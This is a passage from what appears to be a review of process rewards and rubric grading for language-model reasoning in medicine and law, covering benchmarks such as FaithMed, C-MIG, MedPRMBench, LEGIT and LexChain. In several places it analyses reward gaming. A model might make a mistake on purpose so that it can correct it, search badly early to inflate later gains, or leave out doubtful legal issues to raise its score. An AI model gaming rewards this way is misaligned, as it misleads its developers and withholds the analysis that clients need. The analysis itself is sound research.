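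| Stage | One of its criteria | Before training | After training | Drop if left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | Narrows the problem to a specific question | 82.3 | 85.8 | 3.17 |
| Acquire | Searches for the fact that would settle the decision | 27.1 | 50.1 | 8.28 |
| Appraise | Admits when the passages found don't address the question | 23.5 | 44.9 | 9.35 |
| Apply | Checks that the evidence fits this patient | 20.6 | 38.8 | 8.51 |
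| Assess | Names a tempting wrong answer and drops it for a reason | 6.6 | 17.5 | 8.44 |

The stages also depend on each other. Leaving out the criteria for acquiring evidence lowered the appraisal score by 5.92 points, presumably because a model that searches badly finds little evidence worth appraising. This dependence may explain why rewards for whole attempts worked less well. Such rewards give an early search credit or blame for how the model later weighs the evidence, which the search did not determine.

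Compared with training on final answers alone, the step rewards raised this model's average accuracy on seven test sets from 41.0% to 47.8%, and a 4-billion-parameter model's from 56.5% to 61.2%. More than half of the larger model's gain came from one test of medical calculations, where its accuracy rose from 39.0% to 56.5%. Its accuracy on one set of health questions fell from 66.1% to 63.5%.

The rising stage scores are weaker evidence, because the models trained on the same criteria that the researchers used to measure them. Some criteria also reward a way of writing. One, meant to catch doctors who settle on a diagnosis too soon, requires a model to write out a tempting wrong answer and then correct it. A doctor who recognises shingles at once would fail this criterion, and a model could learn to make a mistake on purpose so that it can correct it. *FaithMed* acknowledges that models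 may learn to satisfy the criteria and still make unsupported claims.

### Grading steps by the known diagnosis

Miao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *C-MIG*, do without criteria. They reward two kinds of step, finding documents and summarising them, by how much each raises the probability of the known diagnosis. For a summary s, the gain is

gain = ℓ(a | q, s) − ℓ(a | q),

where q describes the patient, a is the diagnosis and ℓ is the average log-probability of its tokens. Among summaries with a positive gain, only the better half earn a reward. A search earns one if its documents help more than those from the previous search, but no search does if the first one was useless. Without this condition, a model could search badly at first to make its later progress look larger.

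Graders of earlier systems often looked for the exact name of the diagnosis in a step. If the key said "allergic rhinitis", they gave no credit to a step about "allergic sinusitis", although it was clearly relevant. Using probabilities avoids this problem for intermediate steps, but Miao and colleagues still required an exact match for the final diagnosis during training.

A separate model, which doesn't change during training, calculates the probabilities. When the model in training scored its own steps, its average result on four test sets fell from 24.7 to 21.3, probably because its standard kept shifting. (The scores average exact matches with partial credit for related diagnoses.) Using a scoring model specialised in medicine gave the same result, 25.2, as using a smaller general one. Miao and colleagues see this as an advantage, since judging whether a text makes a given answer more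 likely takes no medical expertise. But this also means the method can't detect unsound medicine, and it could reward the doctor in the chest-pain note for wrongly dismissing a heart attack.

With a 3-billion-parameter model, C-MIG scored 24.7, compared with 19.6 for training on final answers and 22.2 for IGPO, an earlier probability-based method in which the model scores itself. With a 7-billion-parameter model, C-MIG scored 27.1, final-answer training 23.3 and IGPO 24.1. Most of C-MIG's lead over IGPO with the smaller model came from the test set that resembled the training data, where C-MIG scored 59.9 and IGPO 53.2. On the other three sets, the lead averaged about 1 point.

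**Early mistakes in reading images.** *Breaking Failure Cascades* (Jung, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) grades answers to questions about medical images sentence by sentence. A language model, GPT-5-mini, marks a sentence as valid if it agrees with a reference explanation or helps to derive the known answer. In answers from four existing models, the earlier the first invalid sentence came, the more often the final answer was wrong. Jung and colleagues took this as a reason to penalize early mistakes most, though difficult images could produce the same pattern by causing both early mistakes and wrong answers.

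Their method, MRPO, changes the credit for individual sentences only if the final answer is wrong. An invalid sentence in position k of K then receives

−exp(1 − (k − 1)/(K − 1)) × |A|,

where |A| is the size of the whole attempt's advantage. Valid sentences receive +|A|. In an answer of five sentences, the penalty is 2.72 times |A| for the first, 1.65 times for the third and 1 times for the last. If the final answer is right, every sentence gets the same credit, so a false statement that did no harm this time draws no penalty of its own.

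On eight test sets, MRPO beat standard reinforcement learning, which gives every word in an answer the same credit, by an average of 0.4 to 1.1 points across four models. It had a larger effect on where the reasoning failed. Before training, 58.6% of the answers examined had their first error in the first 40% of their sentences. Standard training reduced this to 21.6% and MRPO to 13.4%, so most of the improvement did not depend on MRPO's penalty. GPT-5-mini did the grading both in training and in this test, so some of the change may reflect biases in its grading.

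### MedPRMBench: planting mistakes in sound reasoning

Most of these results count correct final answers. *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested directly whether graders can tell sound steps from unsound ones. In one of its examples, step 5 of the reasoning cites a result for AFP, a protein that some tumours release into the blood, but the case mentions no such result. Steps 8 and 9 rely on it. The reasoning still reaches the correct diagnosis, a tumour called an immature teratoma, but a doctor who trusted it would wrongly believe that the patient had been tested for AFP.

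The researchers planted this mistake and all the others. They took questions from seven medical datasets and kept those that GPT-4o-mini, a small model, got wrong in at least four of eight attempts. One dataset already had expert reasoning in numbered steps. For each question from the other six, language models wrote explanations, and the researchers kept one that reached the right answer.

They then turned the generated explanations into graphs. One question was which structure breaks most often when the shoulder dislocates backwards. Three language models extracted 36 short statements from the explanation, each linking two things, such as a movement of the bone and the impact it leads to. Only 10 had the support of at least two models. A program joined phrases that meant the same thing and traced the links to and from the answer. It also looked for shortcuts, which are direct links from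 A to C when the graph already links A to B and B to C, but found none here. Finally, they turned the graph back into a list of steps: the upper arm bone moves backwards, its front strikes the rim of the socket, and the impact crushes part of the bone.

The graph makes it easier to see which steps others depend on and which matter for safety, and so where a mistake would do damage. Zheng and colleagues did not compare it with asking a model to insert errors without a graph, so it is unknown whether the graph produces better test cases.

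Language models then rewrote each list to include one or more of 14 types of error. A program compared the two versions and marked the steps that had changed or were new. On average, a corrupted list has 9.6 steps, of which 3.3 are wrong. The test has 6,500 questions, each with a sound and a corrupted version of the reasoning, and 113,910 step labels. Another 6,870 questions are for training.

The table lists the 14 types, with the share of each that a grader trained on this data caught.

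| Planted error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Changed number, such as a dose | 97.5% |
| Reasonable alternatives dismissed | 96.8% |
| Irrelevant detail treated as a clue | 95.5% |
| Redundant step | 94.6% |
| Circular argument | 91.5% |
| Invented finding | 86.4% |
| Overconfident claim that contradicts the case | 86.3% |
| Too few possible diagnoses considered | 84.9% |
| Patient's circumstances ignored | 81.0% |
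| Causes or events in the wrong order | 73.6% |
| Contradiction between steps | 71.3% |
| Safety check removed | 68.8% |
| Medical fact replaced by a false one | 67.2% |
| Necessary earlier step removed | 53.4% |

The grader did best on mistakes that add something odd to the text. It missed nearly half of the steps affected by a missing prerequisite, such as recommending a scan with contrast dye without checking the patient's kidneys, and almost a third of those affected by a missing safety check. Omissions are also awkward to label, because the program could mark only text that was present and so could record a missing step only through a change in the remaining steps. Including training cases with missing safety checks raised the share caught by 20 points, but also raised false alarms on sound reasoning by 1.6 points.

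### The doctors' review

Eighty-six doctors from top-tier Chinese hospitals reviewed the material. One doctor judged each record's original reasoning and proposed error labels, and a different doctor checked nearly all of these judgments. The checkers corrected 17.1% of the records. The first reviewers found mistakes in the supposedly sound reasoning in 12.2% of records, more often when experts had written it (17.7%) than when language models had (5.3%).

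To measure agreement, two doctors independently reviewed each of 1,000 cases with expert-written reasoning. They gave the same verdict on 84.7% of 5,763 steps, with a kappa of 0.69, which implies that about half of the verdicts would have matched by chance. This is good agreement for a field without formal rules, but the method probably inflated it. Both doctors saw the same proposed labels, and any label a doctor accepted counted as that doctor's own verdict. Two doctors who had to find the mistakes in unmarked text might agree less.

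The researchers kept a doctor's correction only if at least two of three language models supported it, and they dropped 1,600 of about 15,000 cases that failed this test. This protects the data from one doctor's peculiar views, but it also removes cases on which doctors and models disagree, which may be the ones where a model most needs testing.

Reviewing the training data improved the grader. It caught 76.7% of the wrong steps, up from 70.1% without the review, and raised false alarms on 2.1% of sound explanations, down from 5.6%.

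### How well the graders did

Zheng and colleagues tested 20 language models as critics, giving them only instructions, along with several reward models. Their main score is

½ F1(wrong steps) + ½ F1(correct steps).

For wrong steps, F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged steps that are wrong and the share of wrong steps that the grader flags. F1 for correct steps works the same way. A grader that approves every step scores 38.5.

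| Grader | Wrong steps caught | Correct steps accepted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on this data (8 billion parameters) | 75.7% | 95.2% | 86.6 |
| GPT-5.4, instructions only | 79.0% | 74.3% | 75.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, instructions only | 82.5% | 69.1% | 73.7 |
| Best reward model from mathematics | 31.7% | 94.5% | 62.7 |
| Med-PRM | 83.8% | 39.9% | 56.1 |
| QwQ-32B, instructions only | 85.7% | 15.9% | 39.0 |

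Newer models may do better, but GPT-5.4 was the best of the prompted critics. It caught slightly more mistakes than the trained grader, but the trained grader did better overall because it wrongly rejected far fewer correct steps. Med-PRM caught even more mistakes but rejected most of the correct steps. A doctor would soon stop reading warnings from such a grader, but it can still help to rank answers, as it did in the tests above.

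The mathematics reward model missed more than two thirds of the clinical mistakes, and another, trained on PRM800K, caught only 4.7%. Skill at grading mathematics therefore seems to transfer poorly to medicine. Transfer from medicine to mathematics worked better. The medical grader scored 55.3 on ProcessBench without further training, about the same as the model trained on PRM800K.

Most of the trained grader's false alarms occurred in explanations that did contain a mistake, where they do less harm. The grader rejected 4.8% of the correct steps in corrupted explanations. Sound explanations average 8.4 steps. If the grader had rejected their steps independently at the same rate, about a third of these explanations would have contained a false alarm, but only 2.0% did.

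More troublingly, the trained grader gave the same verdict on 96.7% of the steps when each question was replaced with one about an unrelated patient and the reasoning was left unchanged. Even where the mistake was to ignore the patient's circumstances, 96.6% of the verdicts stayed the same. This may be partly because the reasoning often repeats details of the case. But a simple program given only the words of a single step scored 67.6 on a matched sample. Planted mistakes apparently leave traces in the wording, and the trained grader may have learned to spot these instead of checking the reasoning against the patient. Its score of 86.6 is therefore a poor guide to how it would handle naturally occurring mistakes, which Zheng and colleagues say should be tested next.

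The grader's step scores also helped little in choosing answers. When the grader picked the best of 64 answers to each exam question, it did worse than a majority vote in five of six comparisons. Weighting the votes by its scores beat the plain majority in all six, but only by 0.2 to 1.1 points.

### Choosing what to ask and when to stop

Nearly all of these tests begin with a finished description of the patient. The question writer has already chosen which symptoms and test results to include, and has usually supplied everything needed for the answer. The models in *FaithMed* and *C-MIG* choose what to look up, but they search documents and can't ask the patient anything. One of *C-MIG*'s test sets comes from real urology consultations, which the researchers converted into single questions.

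In a consultation, the natural steps are a question to the patient, an examination or a test. Like other actions, they are hard to grade fairly. The doctor seeing the man with chest pain should ask whether the pain spreads to his back, because that could point to a tear in the aorta. The question is a good one even if he says no, but a grade based on how much his reply raised the probability of the right diagnosis would depend on his answer. Averaging over the replies the doctor could have expected would be fairer, though someone would have to estimate how likely each reply was. Even this would undervalue a question about drug allergies, which may prevent a dangerous prescription without changing the diagnosis.

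Deciding when to stop requires judging what is still unknown. Of the criteria described here, *FaithMed*'s final stage comes closest to covering this, and it had the lowest scores of any stage. After training, the two models scored 17.5 and 19.1 out of 100 on it. The grader in *MedPRMBench* also performed worst when a necessary earlier step was missing.

Clinical notes are similarly hard to grade because there is no single correct answer. Every sentence in a note may be accurate while the note omits the patient's penicillin allergy. To catch the omission, a grader needs the patient's record or a recording of the visit, and must judge what the next doctor will need to know.

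## Legal argument

Law students usually learn to write arguments in four steps, known as *IRAC*: state the issue, give the rule that governs it, apply the rule to the facts and draw a conclusion. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) describes a Korean case that fits this scheme well. An insured person died, and the beneficiaries sued the insurance company for payment.

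| Stage | In the insurance case |
|---|---|
| Issue | Must the company pay for this death? |
| Rule | It must pay if the death was an accident that was sudden, fortuitous (a matter of chance) and external |
| Application | The deceased had fainted after drinking several times before, so an existing condition probably caused the death, and the cause was not external |
| Conclusion | The company doesn't have to pay |

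With IRAC, graders can divide legal reasoning into parts that lawyers already know, and they know what to look for in each part. One of its two weaknesses, which Linna and Linna point out, is that it has no place for establishing the facts. In the insurance case, a paramedic's report suggested choking, which would have been an external cause. The court had to decide how much weight to give that report before it could apply the rule. Tests of legal reasoning mostly skip this work because they take their facts from a finished judgment.

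The other weakness is that IRAC's stages are very unequal. The issue and the conclusion may take a sentence each, and a lawyer can look up the rule. Most of the difficulty is in the application, which IRAC treats as a single step.

### Errors in applying a known rule

Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning*, tested almost only how well models apply legal rules to facts. They gave the models 175 multiple-choice questions from a textbook on US civil procedure, each with the relevant rules. In one question, Marla has moved to Denver for a two-year course and may or may not stay afterwards. A person's legal home, or domicile, is where they live and intend to remain indefinitely. Many models misread "indefinitely" in the rule they were given and answered that Marla's domicile was still Montana, because the course lasts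 only two years. In law, the word requires only that she has no definite plan to leave, so her domicile is Colorado.

The researchers sorted faulty steps into three kinds: misinterpretations of the law or the question, irrelevant premises and invented facts. Misinterpretation was the most common. They then compared three scores:

- *soundness*, the share of steps before the conclusion that contain no error;
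- *accuracy*, the share of questions with the right answer;
- *correctness*, the share with the right answer and no error in any step.

GPT-4o, the best of the five models, scored 78% for soundness, 74% for accuracy and only 45% for correctness. So about 40% of its right answers had at least one faulty step. GPT-4o also graded the answers, including its own. In a check against human graders on four other models, it found 84% to 91% of the faulty steps.

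Much of what the models wrote repeated the question, and most errors were in the smaller part that drew new inferences. A high soundness score is therefore weaker evidence of good reasoning than it seems, since a model could raise it by restating more of the facts. The models are from 2024 or earlier. Current ones would probably make fewer mistakes, but restated facts would still inflate their scores.

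### Recall of the experts' elements

One remedy is to divide the application into smaller parts. *Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning...* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) does this for 1,389 Chinese decisions on insider trading. Legal experts turned IRAC into a template that records facts such as when the inside information arose, when the trader learned of it, what the trader bought or sold and how much they gained. An average decision fills 43 fields. Trained graduate students independently annotated more than 900 decisions, with an agreement (alpha) of 0.83.

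A model reads the case and writes an analysis, which earns a score for *IRAC recall*:

IRAC recall = (1/N) Σ Oᵢ / Rᵢ,

where N is the number of cases, Rᵢ is the number of fields in the experts' version of case i, and Oᵢ is the number that the model's analysis matches. An analysis that matches 28 of 43 fields scores 65%. Dates and amounts must match exactly. For descriptions, a program turns both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and accepts the match if their similarity is at least 0.6.

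This score misses some things a lawyer would object to. It measures only recall, so false or irrelevant additions don't lower it. Contradictory statements might also count as a match when they have nearly the same words and subject, such as "He knew about the merger" and "He did not know about the merger."

DeepSeek-R1 also graded each analysis A, B or C for its logic. Its own analyses scored 95 out of 100 for logic but only 66% for IRAC recall. An older OpenAI model, o1-mini, had the highest recall, 72%, but scored 70 for logic. Yu and colleagues conclude that an analysis can seem coherent and still differ from the reasoning that legal decisions follow. DeepSeek-R1 may have graded its own analyses too leniently, though legal experts agreed with 88% of its grades on a sample of 380 analyses from all the models. Low recall may also be partly harmless, if a sound argument can omit some of the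 43 fields.

Telling the models to follow the experts' path had mixed effects. GPT-4o's recall rose from 66% to 72%, but DeepSeek-R1's fell from 66% to 59%, and its score for logic fell from 95 to 63. Legal experts who read such analyses found misapplied provisions and invented content, and suspected that the imposed structure had disrupted the models' own reasoning. Models did better when they planned their own path. Steps that are useful for grading an argument may therefore work poorly as instructions for writing one.

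### The stages of a tort case

The right stages also depend on the area of law. Xie, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LexChain*, worked with Chinese tort cases, which concern civil wrongs such as causing a traffic accident or defaming someone. They consulted judges and lawyers and divided the reasoning into three modules:

1. Identify the parties, the type of dispute and the statutes that apply.
2. Decide whether each defendant is liable, which depends on conduct, harm, causation and fault. Then work out the total damages and multiply them by the defendant's share of the responsibility.
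3. Summarise the judgment.

If the losses come to 100,000 yuan and the defendant is 70% responsible, the compensation is 70,000 yuan. An error in either number carries through to the compensation, much as it would in algebra.

The benchmark contains 1,000 real judgments. GPT-4o compares seven elements of a model's analysis with those in the court's judgment. Two annotators checked 300 of GPT-4o's ratings. Their initial verdicts had a kappa of 0.62, and in their final verdicts they accepted 95% of the ratings.

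The table shows two models' scores. The weights are not stated, but these reproduce the published totals.

| Element | Weight | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1, told to follow the stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiffs | 2 | 97.2 | 98.1 |
| Defendants | 2 | 87.1 | 92.5 |
| Type of dispute | 1 | 9.9 | 58.4 |
| Statutes | 2 | 10.4 | 44.3 |
| Liability | 2 | 18.1 | 41.7 |
| Total damages | 2 | 20.1 | 37.8 |
| Judgment | 1 | 18.7 | 42.9 |
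| Overall | 12 | 41.2 | 60.8 |

Naming the parties accounts for a third of the total score but takes hardly any legal reasoning. Without that part, GPT-4o's score would be 15.7 and DeepSeek-R1's 43.6. Other models have since overtaken both, but the weighting affects every overall score on this benchmark.

Xie and colleagues also trained three small models on general legal syllogisms, which state a rule, the facts and a conclusion. This made all three worse at tort cases. Qwen3-8B's score fell from 48.8 to 39.7, while training it instead on analyses that followed the tort stages raised its score to 55.4. But the tort analyses came from the same kind of judgment as the test, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the stages themselves.

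### LEGIT: a tree of issues for each case

*LexChain* uses the same stages for every tort case, while LEGIT, a dataset built by Lee and colleagues, gives each case its own steps. LEGIT contains 24,406 civil and administrative judgments from Korean district courts, 300 of them for testing. A language model turned each judgment into a tree, with the plaintiff's claim and the court's final order at the top and the issues on which the order depends below. Each issue includes what a party argued and what the court decided, and may divide into further issues. The researchers corrected the test cases by hand.

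A model receives the facts and the claim, and predicts the order with reasons. Its score, out of 10, is

score = 5F + (2/N)C + (3/N)K.

F is 1 if the final order is right and 0 otherwise. N is the number of issues below the top of the tree, C is how many of them the response mentions, and K is how many it mentions and decides as the court did.

For illustration, suppose the insurance case has four issues. The main issue is whether the death was an insured accident, and the three sub-issues are whether it was sudden, fortuitous and external. Suppose also that the court found the death sudden and fortuitous but not external, and dismissed the claim. With four issues, each is worth 0.5 points for coverage and 0.75 for correctness.

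| Response | Final order | Coverage | Correctness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismisses the claim after deciding all four issues as the court did | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Dismisses it, saying only that this was not an insured accident | 5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 6.25 |
| Dismisses it, arguing only that the policy had expired | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Orders payment after discussing all four issues but finding the cause external | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

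The last response loses correctness points on two issues, because its mistake about the cause also makes it wrong about the insured accident. OpenAI's o3 made this kind of mistake in the real case when it relied on the paramedic's report and concluded that the cause was choking. A smaller model never listed the three conditions and so analysed the wrong things. Across the test cases, models were more likely to decide an issue wrongly if they had missed all the issues below it, and even more likely if they had decided one of those issues wrongly.

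GPT-4.1 scored highest of the 12 models tested, with an average of 5.71. The model dates from 2025, so its score is no longer a good guide to what current models can do.

Seven licensed lawyers, in two groups that could not communicate, marked responses to 44 cases with 300 issues. The two groups' scores agreed, with an alpha of 0.87, which is very high for legal work. GPT and Gemini models agreed with the lawyers at 0.62 to 0.74, and a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters at only 0.20. The models were too lenient, often accepting a legal concept that was similar to the court's but not the same.

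The lawyers had the court's answer to each issue and only had to decide whether the response contained it, which is easier than judging an argument from scratch. Half the score also depends on the final order, which is relatively easy to check. The alpha of 0.87 therefore shows that lawyers can apply the rubric consistently, but not that they would agree on which arguments are good.

Lee and colleagues also had models give each response one overall score from 0 to 10. The models could consult the full judgment and descriptions of what scores of 0, 3, 7 and 10 meant. Every pair of models agreed more closely when they scored issue by issue with the tree. This comparison involved only models, so it shows only that the tree makes them more consistent with each other.

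**Training on the score.** The researchers then trained a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters, using the LEGIT score as the reward. For comparison, they trained another copy that earned 10 points for the right final order and nothing for its reasoning.

| Training | Average LEGIT score |
|---|---|
| None | 4.02 |
| Final order only | 4.31 |
| Full LEGIT score | 4.77 |

The model trained on the full score also predicted the final order better than the model trained only on the final order. This is one of the few direct comparisons outside mathematics in which grading the reasoning also improved the outcomes. However, each result comes from a single training run, and training on the full score took more than twice as long.

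Training on the full score made the model's decisions more accurate, but the model mentioned fewer issues. The incentive to omit issues comes indirectly, through the final order. Mentioning an issue earns points even if the model decides it wrongly, but discussing it may make the final order less likely to be right. In a case with seven issues, the median in the dataset, an issue that the model mentions but decides wrongly adds 2/7, or about 0.29 points. If discussing it lowers the chance of the right final order by more than about 6 percentage points, the model loses more points on average than it gains. It can therefore score higher by leaving out doubtful issues, which are often the ones a client most needs to hear about.

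Giving an untrained model relevant statutes and precedents improved both coverage and correctness, but the overall gain was smaller, at about 0.4 points. Lee and colleagues suggest combining the two methods. Another option is to give coverage more weight in the formula, but the model might then mention many issues without analysing them.

### LegalReasoner: finding and correcting bad steps

A low grade can also prompt a correction before the model finishes its argument. Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LegalReasoner*, built such a system from 58,130 Hong Kong cases. One model identifies the points in dispute and reasons about them step by step. A second model, the verifier, gives each step three scores between 0 and 1:

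- *Correctness* is whether the step fits the facts and follows legal logic.
- *Progress* is whether it moves the argument towards a judgment.
- *Potential* is the share of sampled continuations that reach the court's decision.

The potential score applies the soft label from *Math-Shepherd* to law and has the same weakness, since an unsound step scores well if it leads to the right result. Shi and colleagues guard against this by using the lowest of the three scores as the step's final score. Suppose a step applies the wrong legal test but favours the side that won, and scores 0.3 for correctness, 0.8 for progress and 0.9 for potential. Its final score is 0.3, below the system's threshold of 0.5. If the scores were averaged, the step would get 0.67 and pass.

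When a step scores below the threshold, the system classifies the error as one of eight types defined by legal experts, each with its own remedy. If the step misapplies a legal principle, the system retrieves the relevant statutes and precedents and checks each requirement again. If the conclusion doesn't match the facts, it traces the step back to the evidence. If the compensation is wrong, it recalculates the amount with a short program.

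The test was whether the system could predict if the court would support or reject the plaintiff's claim.

| System | Accuracy on Hong Kong cases |
|---|---|
| Same base model, trained to predict judgments | 72.4% |
| LegalReasoner without checking and correction | 74.5% |
| Best of 10 responses, chosen by the legal step verifier | 76.8% |
| OpenAI's o1 | 77.2% |
| Full LegalReasoner | 80.3% |

Other ways of choosing among ten responses, including a verifier that graded only the outcome, reached about 74% to 75%. Step grading was therefore slightly better for selection, and using the grades to correct mistakes improved results further. But the correction stage can also look up statutes and similar cases, so some of its benefit may come from that extra information.

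All three scores depend on the court's decision. GPT-4 produced the training labels for correctness and progress by comparing each step with the court's reasoning and judgment. Potential counts continuations that agree with the court's result. GPT-4 also used the court's reasoning to expand the case descriptions so that they contained enough facts to support the decision. GPT-4 and legal experts then removed passages that revealed the decision. A lawyer with a new case has to find the facts without knowing which ones the court will consider important.

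Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *LawThinker*, object that LegalReasoner's verifier mainly checks whether a step helps to reach the right result. This is a little unfair, given the separate correctness score, but their example shows why a step's correctness matters even when the result is right. A man who has paid child support discovers that he isn't the father and wants to reclaim the money. One model correctly answers that he can, but bases its answer on Article 985 of China's Civil Code because the article mentions unjust enrichment. According to Yang and colleagues, that article does not apply, and the correct basis is Article 122. An appeal court may overturn a judgment that rests on the wrong statute, even if the result was right.

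Their system, like *FaithMed*, ends a step at each search for material. It must then check whether the material is accurate and fits the facts, and whether the model has followed the required procedure. The accuracy check can use the text of the statute.

### LexReward: four qualities of a chain

*LexReward* (Cai, Dai and colleagues, 2026) grades legal reasoning on four qualities: *order* (reasons come before the conclusions they support), *completeness* (no essential step is missing), *correctness* (each step does its proper job in the argument) and *non-redundancy* (steps don't repeat or contradict each other). For tasks with prescribed steps, a program applies these criteria. It can confirm that an analysis of causation is present and in the right place, but that is little evidence that the analysis is legally sound. For other tasks, a language model checks whether the facts and legal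 grounds support each inference.

These grades often produced ties, so the researchers trained a reward model to make finer distinctions. They collected responses from five models and paired better-graded responses with worse-graded ones. If y⁺ is the better response to question x and y⁻ the worse, training minimises

−log σ(R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻)),

where R is the reward model's score and σ is a function that turns the difference into a probability. The result is one score for the whole response. The reward model has learned from grades for the reasoning, but it can't tell the model in training which step was bad.

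Cai and colleagues first trained Qwen3-8B to imitate highly graded responses. They then trained it further with reinforcement learning, using either the reward model or a reward for correct final answers. The scores are for *LexChain*.

| Training | Statutes | Liability | Damages | Judgment | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.10 | 34.30 | 28.45 | 26.46 | 53.55 |
| Imitation | 39.40 | 35.05 | 35.15 | 36.06 | 55.99 |
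| Imitation, then outcome reward | 37.90 | 35.55 | 34.00 | 37.64 | 55.29 |
| Imitation, then reward model | 39.55 | 35.20 | 36.70 | 38.49 | 56.40 |

The pattern is what supporters of step grading would expect, but the differences are very small. The outcome reward improved the judgment but made the statutes and damages worse, while the reward model improved all four elements at least slightly. Imitation alone added 2.44 points to the overall score. The reward model then added another 0.41, which put it 1.11 points ahead of the outcome reward. The results have no error margins, and another training run could plausibly change the order.

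The reward model's advantage was also small when it only had to select a response. Its choices among the five models' responses scored 50.46 on *LexChain*, compared with 50.19 for a general reward model with no special legal training. Random choices would have scored about 45.4.

In this study, a separate reward for content worked better than grading how an argument's steps fitted together. The content reward checks whether a response has the right people, facts, statutes and decisions. On a different set of legal tests, it raised the average score from 60.6 to 66.7, while an outcome reward reached 60.9.

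### Balancing several rewards

A legal response can earn separate rewards for its answer, citations, style and reasoning, but these may pull the model in different directions. A reward can also stop being useful once the model has learned what it teaches. Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, propose a method for this problem. The main reward, for correct answers, stays on throughout. Six extra rewards take turns:

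R = R_main + Σ αᵢRᵢ,

where αᵢ is 1 while extra reward i is active and 0 otherwise. The program regularly tests the model on a separate set of cases. If the best score has barely improved over the last four tests, it switches off the current extra reward, returns the model to its best saved version and starts the next one.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and tested it on 3,462 real Chinese cases.

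| Reinforcement learning | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7667 |
| Main reward only | 0.7684 |
| Main reward and all six extras at once | 0.7671 |
| Extras in turn, without returning to the best version | 0.7718 |
| Extras in turn, returning to the best version | 0.7786 |

Using all the rewards together was no better than using the main one alone, which suggests that adding more legal criteria to a reward may not help. Alternating between them did help, but scores across all these setups differed by only about 0.012. An earlier change, made during imitation training, had a larger effect. The long reasoning had outweighed the short answers, and giving each its own weight raised the score from 0.7399 to 0.7667.

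Four of the six extra rewards concern format or style. The other two check whether a cited statute exists and whether it is consistent with the conclusion. None of them grades the application step by step, so the experiment is better evidence on how to combine rewards than on whether step grading works in law.

### The court's judgment as an answer key

Nearly all these methods use a court's judgment as the right answer. That makes sense for predicting what a court will do, which is often what a client wants to know, but it is much less clear that a judgment can show which argument is better.

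Suppose the insurance case comes before three judges. Two dismiss the claim. The third writes a dissent that considers the same four issues but trusts the paramedic's report, finds that choking was an external cause and would order payment. Under LEGIT's formula, the dissent scores 3.5, while a response containing only "claim dismissed" scores 5. If one of the other judges had agreed with the dissent, the same text would have been the judgment and scored 10.

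The datasets mostly avoid this problem through their choice of cases. LEGIT uses district courts, and Shi and colleagues left out Hong Kong's two highest courts because those courts' case descriptions were often incomplete. Trial courts usually issue a single judgment, whereas appeal courts and international courts such as the European Court of Human Rights often publish dissents. But even without a dissent, more than one answer may have been reasonable. A higher court may also reverse the judgment later, and the answer key would then reward reasoning that the higher court rejected.

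Lee and colleagues also excluded cases in which the judge had discretion: criminal cases, where a judge may choose any sentence within a range, and civil judgments with terms such as "compensation for damages" or "negligence rate". This makes the final order a fairer answer key, but it leaves out much of what courts do. *LexChain* consists of the kind of case that LEGIT excludes, and it grades models on the damages and on each defendant's share of the responsibility. Two careful judges might well divide that responsibility differently, one 70–30 and the other 60–40. The cases that remain in LEGIT can still involve close questions of fact, such as what caused the death in the insurance case.

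Lee and colleagues found at least 25 Supreme Court decisions that stood for the same rule about fraudulent transfers of property, but each judgment cited only one or two of them. A model could cite a good precedent that the judgment didn't, so the researchers decided not to grade citations. Grading issues can cause the same problem, because the tree contains only what the judgment discusses, and a strong argument that neither party thought of gets no credit.

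Some graders don't need a court's judgment. *LeMAJ* (2025) divides an answer into small, self-contained pieces of legal information and has a language model grade each piece without a reference answer. *GreekBarBench* (2025) uses questions from the Greek bar exams and grades the facts, the cited articles and the analysis separately. Its rubrics mark passages that graders should look for, which brought model graders closer to human experts. Unlike a judgment, which has to settle who wins, an exam's model answer is written to show what a good answer contains, though it can still favour one line of argument.

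LEGIT's coverage points are already fairly neutral, because a majority and a dissent usually discuss the same issues. For the remaining points, a developer could turn both opinions into answer keys and give a response the higher of its two scores. The developer could also use split decisions to test the graders. If a grader scored majority opinions well above dissents even when it didn't know who had won, that would suggest that the winning arguments tend to be better. If the gap appeared only when the grader knew the result, its step grades would mostly reflect who won. None of these studies ran that test.

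## Research plans and scientific work

A lawsuit usually ends in a judgment that can be used to grade legal reasoning, if imperfectly, but a research plan may take years to produce a result, and the result can be a poor guide to the quality of the plan. Suppose two teams want to find out whether text-message reminders help people take their blood-pressure tablets. The first team randomly assigns 400 patients to get reminders or not, and counts their tablets with electronic bottle caps. The second sends reminders to 30 volunteers and asks them afterwards whether they took more tablets than before. If reminders don't work, the first team finds no benefit, even though its plan was sound. If they do work, the second team reaches the right conclusion by luck, because its volunteers might well have reported taking more tablets even if the reminders had no effect.

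Carrying out a plan just to grade it is expensive, and in medicine, a model trained this way would have its early, bad plans tested on patients. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) therefore grade plans before anyone carries them out, much as a supervisor criticises a student's proposal.

Most researchers in this area grade research plans by criteria instead of steps. A step is a passage at one point in an argument, and a grader judges it based on what came before. A criterion is something the finished plan should contain, such as "compares the patients with a group that gets no reminders". The plan can meet it in any paragraph, or partly in two. Failing one criterion doesn't affect the others, so the first-error rule isn't useful here. Criteria catch omissions, which step graders often miss, but they don't test whether the parts of a plan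 fit together. For example, a plan could meet one criterion by recruiting only newly diagnosed patients and another by using ten years of those patients' prescription records.

### Ought's subtasks

Reppert and colleagues had earlier tried to supervise research work step by step. Their program answered questions about published clinical trials, such as whether a trial used a placebo and what the placebo was. Each of the program's subtasks was a separate request to a language model, so the steps had clear boundaries. A developer checked the subtasks and repaired those that failed, but did not use the checks as rewards for training the program.

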